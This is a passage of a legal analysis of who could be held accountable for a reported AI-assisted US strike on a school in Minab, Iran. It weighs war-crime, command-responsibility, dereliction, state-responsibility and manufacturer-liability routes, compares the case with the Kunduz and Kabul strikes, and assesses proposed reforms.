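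The mission says that the American failure to update the database and confirm that the building was military "went beyond mere negligence". It says the United States acted recklessly, directing the strikes while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, adds that the United States did not adequately verify the intelligence it relied on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. American officials' leaked accounts do not include this claim. Both accounts could be true, since planners might have thought that the building was military and that the commander was inside.

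The finding is serious, but it would not be enough to convict anyone. It depends on recklessness being sufficient for a war crime, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court's. It also describes what "the US" was aware of, while a prosecutor would have to prove that an individual defendant knew enough about the risk. A state's knowledge can be spread among many officials who each know only part of it. The word "indiscriminate" is also open to dispute because, as Opinio Juris notes, lawyers normally apply it to attackers who do not care what they hit, and these missiles hit the building they were aimed at.

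The US government rejected the report. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, citing what it called the Human Rights Council's anti-American and antisemitic rhetoric, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Pentagon declined to comment. These statements criticize the body that commissioned the report but do not explain how the school became a target. In June, Trump had said that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, which may well be true but does not answer an accusation of recklessness.

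The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in the city of Lamerd, but US Central Command denies striking the city that day. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled a discussion of the report for 21 September. The mission cannot bring criminal cases, though national courts or the ICC could use its findings. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so the court could take the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred it. The United States could veto a referral.

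### Commanders and "digital subordinates"

Article 28 of the Rome Statute can make commanders liable for crimes they did not order. A prosecutor must show that forces under a commander's effective control committed a crime, that he knew or should have known about it, and that he failed to do what was necessary and reasonable to prevent it or to have it investigated. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so the prosecutor need not prove what the commander actually knew, but must still prove that his subordinates committed a crime. If everyone below the commander honestly mistook a school for part of a military base, they committed no crime, and he is not liable under Article 28.

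Scharf and Bazzy propose treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders must train their subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For an AI system, training would mean testing it and correcting its errors, and intervening would mean monitoring it and stopping it when necessary. The people behind the system would face the discipline. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of the system, because these people can influence which targets it proposes.

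The idea of a "digital subordinate" describes well what a careful commander should do, but it is a weak basis for a conviction. A subordinate must have committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy, and "digital subordinate" is an analogy. Civilian engineers would be even harder to convict, because Article 28 requires proof that a civilian superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

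Scharf and Bazzy also propose charging people as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. They cite the ICC's 2014 conviction of the Congolese rebel Germain Katanga, who contributed significantly to an attack on the village of Bogoro while knowing that crimes were likely. But Katanga helped people who meant to kill civilians, whereas an engineer whose program misleads an honest officer is not helping anyone commit a crime.

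Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake would go further and hold people criminally responsible for taking part in a shared enterprise, such as an AI-assisted targeting operation, whatever they individually intended. Scharf and Bazzy discuss this proposal and reply that the doctrine behind it still requires the crime to have been foreseeable, and that critics call it "guilt by association". They are right to reject the proposal, because it would also be unfair to imprison an analyst for what other people did with her honest work.

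Political leaders might also be liable. Lawfare, a legal site, argues that investigators should ask whether Hegseth's dismantling of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme helped make the attack possible. It may have done, but a policy that made mistakes more likely is not enough for liability under Article 28.

American military law offers a lesser charge, dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes an analysis that calls Article 92 a more realistic basis for prosecution than the Rome Statute. A prosecutor has to prove that someone had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but not that they meant to hit a school.

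This route fits the facts much better. Reviewers looked at the building several times without correcting the entry, and at least some of them may have had a duty to correct it. The commanders' position is less clear because target vetting, the most relevant check, is optional, so a commander who skipped it may not have broken any rule. The offence carries lighter penalties than a war crime and does not apply to the defence secretary, and the armed forces themselves decide whether to prosecute.

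### State responsibility

A state can be held responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the law of state responsibility, a claimant must show that the state's conduct broke one of its international obligations, and the acts of its armed forces count as its conduct. If the United States failed to take feasible precautions, it owes reparation for the resulting harm, regardless of which office made the mistake.

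The two obstacles that trouble prosecutors matter little here, and it would hardly matter whether an AI system took part. The analyst's unread remark, the outdated entry and the rushed approval all count as American conduct, so nobody has to divide the fault among them. Opacity is less of a problem because Iran could use satellite images, the school's website and the painted walls to show how easily the attackers could have identified the school. The United States would struggle to reply that checking was not feasible, because it had chosen the date of the attack.

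The difficulty is finding a court that can hear the case. The International Court of Justice can do so only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and in 2018 it announced its withdrawal from a 1955 treaty with Iran that had allowed such cases. Families who sued in another country would face state immunity, which the International Court of Justice upheld in 2012 even for Nazi war crimes.

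Iran did get a case before the court after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, because both countries belonged to treaties on civil aviation. They settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting liability. The payment was $300,000 for each victim who earned wages and $150,000 for each who did not. No similar treaty obviously covers an attack on a school.

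### *Koohi* and the manufacturer's immunity

Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 also sued in the United States. In *Koohi v. United States*, they brought claims against the government and the companies involved in building the Aegis combat system, which they said was defectively designed. A federal appeals court in California ruled against them in 1992.

The court said that judges could hear such a case but that Congress had excluded it. The law that lets people sue the American government for negligence makes an exception for "combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war, and the court applied this exception to the undeclared fighting with Iran. It protected the manufacturers for the same reason. In its view, Congress intended the armed forces to owe no duty of reasonable care to people they direct force against in combat, and a claim against the companies would have imposed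 that duty indirectly.

The families therefore never had the chance to prove that Aegis was defective. Even a perfect record of what the computer had displayed could not have saved their case. Immunity can be a bigger obstacle to claims against manufacturers than the difficulty of finding out what a system did.

Palantir would probably raise the same defence to a claim over Minab. It could also argue that the government supplied the wrong entry and that Maven displayed it as designed. The best argument against the company would be that it let staff believe Maven would flag old intelligence. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a supplier that follows the government's specifications can escape liability for a design defect, but only if it warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not. What Palantir told Central Command could therefore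 matter a great deal, but the records of those communications are not public.

### Legal review of new weapons

An army can also catch some problems before it uses a system. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol, so Article 36 does not bind them as a treaty rule. Pentagon policy still requires legal reviews of weapons.

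An autonomous drone is clearly a weapon, but lawyers disagree about software that only recommends targets. Scharf and Bazzy think that systems such as Lavender and Gospel require review. The best argument for this is that software changes how an army fights if it produces targets much faster than people can, which makes it part of a "method". One could reply that maps and intelligence reports also influence every strike, and nobody reviews them as weapons. But reviewing the software would serve the rule's purpose, because a program that systematically mistakes civilians for fighters can cause as many unlawful deaths as a badly designed missile.

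But review might not have saved the school. A reviewer assesses what a system will do in normal use, and could easily have approved Maven without learning of one wrong entry. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* contrasts this with Article 57, the rule on precautions, which requires attackers to verify each target. It argues that this duty covers every stage of targeting, including those where software classifies objects. Approval of the program therefore does not excuse anyone from checking the building.

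A useful review of Maven should cover how it handles old records. Bo says that platforms like Maven can flag the age of data and prompt further checks, so failing to configure them properly would violate the duty to take precautions. But officials later told Bloomberg that staff had expected Maven to flag dated intelligence, apparently without reason. If Maven had the function but it was off, whoever configured it is at fault. If it lacked the function, a competent review should have found this before anyone relied on it. Frequent updates also make review harder, because findings about last year's model may barely apply to the one in use today.

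### Minab by each route

| Route | What a claimant or prosecutor must show | Facts that help | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime by intent | Someone knew the building was civilian and attacked it | It was visibly a school | No known evidence that anyone who ordered the strike knew |
| War crime by recklessness | Someone realised it might well be civilian and went ahead | Reported warnings about outdated records | Disputed legal standard; unclear who saw a warning about this target |
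| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime that a commander should have known about | The same warnings | An honest mistake leaves no underlying crime |
| Dereliction of duty | A service member neglected a legal duty | Repeated reviews left the entry uncorrected | Target vetting was optional; the military decides whether to prosecute |
| State responsibility | American forces broke a rule, such as the duty to take precautions | All the failures count together | No court with clear jurisdiction |
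| Claim against Palantir | A defect or a failure to warn caused the deaths | Staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old data | Immunity for combat; the wrong entry came from the government |

### The record after Kunduz and Kabul

Few soldiers faced punishment for mistaken strikes before armies used AI, so AI alone doesn't explain the lack of accountability. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates led the aircraft's sensors to an empty field, so the crew picked the nearest large building that roughly matched the description. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the aircraft had taken off early without that information. MSF telephoned the military during the attack, which lasted about half an hour.

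General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told the Senate that the strike was a mistake, according to *“Mistakes” in War* (2024). A military inquiry found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, with measures such as suspension, reprimands and retraining, but charged nobody with a crime. The Pentagon said this was because "war crime" normally means an intentional act. Human Rights Watch argued in a letter to the defense secretary that recklessness could be enough.

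On 29 August 2021, a drone crew followed a white car through Kabul for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker, and the supposed explosives were probably water containers. A missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. An Air Force inquiry found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of law. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though the general who led the inquiry said a viewer could easily have missed it.

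The files that Azmat Khan studied show the same pattern on a larger scale. None of the more than 1,300 assessments recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

So impunity for mistaken strikes does predate AI. The crews in Kunduz and Kabul escaped prosecution because American officials treated only intentional acts as war crimes and because the armed forces investigated themselves. A learned model that nobody could explain would have given them another excuse, but they avoided prosecution without it. The Pentagon's openness has changed more than its record on prosecution. It published a redacted report on Kunduz within seven months but had published none on Minab after more than eight, a delay that has little to do with software.

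### Proposed repairs

In two articles called *War Torts* (2016 and 2022), Rebecca Crootof proposes making states pay for civilian harm without proof that anyone was at fault. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim damages. The 2016 proposal covers serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, while the 2022 proposal covers civilian harm from any weapon, whether or not the attack was lawful. A family would only have to show that the state's attack caused the harm, which would avoid most of the problems of intent, opacity and distributed causation.

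The main objection is that states would have to agree to it, and those that carry out the most strikes would owe the most. They might also come to treat payment as a fee for killing. At the rates of the 1996 settlement, compensation for the 123 children and 34 adults whom Airwars identified at Minab would come to about $29 million before inflation, assuming that every adult earned wages. That is too little to restrain a government fighting a major war, but it would help the families. A state that had to pay for each death would have to count the deaths, but it would also have a new reason to deny that a strike was its own.

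A crime of recklessness would threaten individuals with prosecution. *“Mistakes” in War* proposes changing the law of armed conflict to include legal responsibility for recklessness, along with reforms to the system as a whole. Limiting the offence to recklessness about what one is attacking would answer the objection that it criminalises lawful attacks. But officers who fear prison may stop writing down their doubts. At Minab, the best evidence of recklessness is the reported warnings in the targeting systems, and a headquarters could remove such warnings to avoid prosecution. The offence would therefore work only alongside a duty to keep records.

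Bo recommends better logs of decisions, perhaps using blockchain, which stores entries so that later changes are easy to detect. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, wants an inquiry to examine all available information regardless of its classification, including mission records and video from the time. Outlook India reports that children gathered around their teachers after the first missile and that a second one then struck. An inquiry with such records could settle legally important questions, such as how much time passed between the missiles, whether anyone was watching, and whether they could still have diverted the second one.

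Armies object that releasing logs would reveal intelligence sources and the weaknesses of their systems. This is a fair reason to keep some details from the public, but not from a court or an investigator with security clearance. Outsiders cannot use the logs if the government will not release them.

Congress could force some disclosure. Besides the House provision on the Minab report, a draft Senate bill would seek to compel the release of that report and other investigations into civilian harm. In mid-October negotiators were still working on a common text, The Straits Times reported. The House version would let the Pentagon delay, and a report to a committee need not become public. Disclosure would not settle whether anyone is liable, but it would give prosecutors and claimants information they could use.

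Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty with enforceable obligations for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. He says the UN experts' latest text assigns no responsibility to those companies. Liability could encourage companies to test their weapons better and give clearer warnings. But they would probably demand that governments cover their losses, and suing them would be a poor remedy when the army's own data was wrong.

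Others think that existing law is enough. Castellanos-Jankiewicz attributes to Michael Schmitt the view that whoever deploys an autonomous system remains responsible for what it does and for the precautions taken beforehand. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that a commander who launches a jammed drone that kills unforeseeably, with nobody watching, is unlikely to be prosecuted.

Schmitt's side has the stronger argument in the case of Minab. The duty to take precautions, the offence of dereliction and the rules on state responsibility already cover most of what reportedly went wrong. But the government accused of breaking the law controls the evidence, decides whether to prosecute its own officers, and can refuse to appear before an international court. A new treaty would face the same problem unless it created a body with the power to investigate.

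Better enforcement would achieve very little when a careful launch kills someone unforeseeably. If the army took every feasible precaution, it broke no rule, and there is nobody a court should punish. The victim's family, however, would have no right to compensation. Of these proposals, only Crootof's later one would clearly give them that right.
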